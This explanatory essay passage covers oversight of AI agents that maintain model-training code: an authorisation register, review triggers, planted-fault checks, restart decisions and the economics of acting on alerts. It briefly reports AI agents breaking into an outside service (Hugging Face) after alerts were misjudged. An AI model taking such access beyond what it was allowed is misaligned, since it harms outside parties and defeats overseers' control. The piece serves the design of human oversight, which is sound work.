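Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that outside organisations can do the work instead. The point about expertise has some merit, but officials can read test results without running the tests, and the government could supervise the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to set standards for AI auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. They would also let some regulators see the full reports. Government is most needed in deciding how much evaluators see, which is currently up to the company being assessed.

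### A standing review, worked through

Suppose an AI company uses an agent to maintain the code that trains its models. This job deserves close attention because a fault could pass to every later model. The company keeps an entry for the agent in a register:

| | |
|---|---|
| Works for | The training team, 40 engineers |
| May do | Read the training code, propose changes, and install small changes without approval |
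| May not do | Change monitors or grant permissions |
| Computing power | Up to 200 chips |
| Permissions expire | 31 March |
| Who may stop it | The duty safety officer, without asking anyone |
| Who may restart it | The safety board, after hearing from an outside evaluator |

A review every three months would catch some problems too late. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face 59 days after the first note on the shared server. If similar trouble could begin at any point in a 90-day cycle, about a third of such episodes would run from first sign to break-in without a review. The company therefore names events that trigger a review at once:

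- The agent gets a new model or a new permission.
- It uses more than 200 chips.
- A monitor raises a serious alert.
- People find fewer of the harmless faults that the safety team plants in the agent's work.

In January the safety team plants 20 faults and the engineers find 18. In February they find only 11 of 20, so the share they miss has risen from 10% to 45%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred, so the safety officer investigates and learns that the engineers have been approving changes in batches. The agent has the same model and permissions as before, so a test of the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

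The officer withdraws the agent's permission to install changes until the engineers are reading them again. In March the team asks to renew all the agent's permissions. The board now has to consider everything the agent would be allowed to do, including a request from another team to let it choose training data. The board renews the old permissions for three months and refuses the new one, because the agent could do more harm with control of both the code and the data than with control of either alone.

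After a serious alert, the hardest decision is when to restart the agent. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The company won't want to wait that long. It could restart the agent sooner with permission only to read and propose changes, since most of the danger comes from what the agent can change itself.

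Anthropic already reviews models before deploying them internally, and EconoTimes reports that the company has introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. Two weeks is enough for many tests, but it won't reveal how much authority the model will accumulate over the following months.

### An alert that nobody acts on

The standing review would have failed if the safety officer had seen the February figures and attributed them to a busy month for the engineers. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake with alerts on 27 June, and more monitors would have given them more alerts to misjudge.

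There are understandable reasons to ignore an alert. Suppose that stopping an agent for a day costs the company $2 million and that a real incident, which the stop would prevent, would do $1 billion of damage. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

$2 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.2%.

But the company might bear only a tenth of the damage, with the rest falling on other people. Stopping the agent would then benefit the company only if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2%. An officer who thinks that chance is 1% should stop the agent for everyone's sake, but doing so would lose the company money on average. Making the company liable for the full damage would make the two thresholds equal. Protecting the officer's job after a false alarm would also help.

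Outside evaluators face the same difficulty, since they can report a danger but usually can't stop it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed an early-warning threshold will matter only if somebody at the company or in government has to respond to it.

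Drift is even easier to ignore, because the alert may be a report that a popular system now does a lot. The company's board can read that report and renew every permission. If the board doesn't weigh the evidence, its decision is ill-considered, but someone can still challenge it.

An expiry date helps with inattention because the agent stops if nobody does anything. That is a sensible default for an agent that writes training code, where a lapse means losing a morning's work, but it would be a bad one for an AI that answers emergency calls. Whoever runs that service would have to arrange for people to take over before the expiry date, and practise the handover while the AI still worked.
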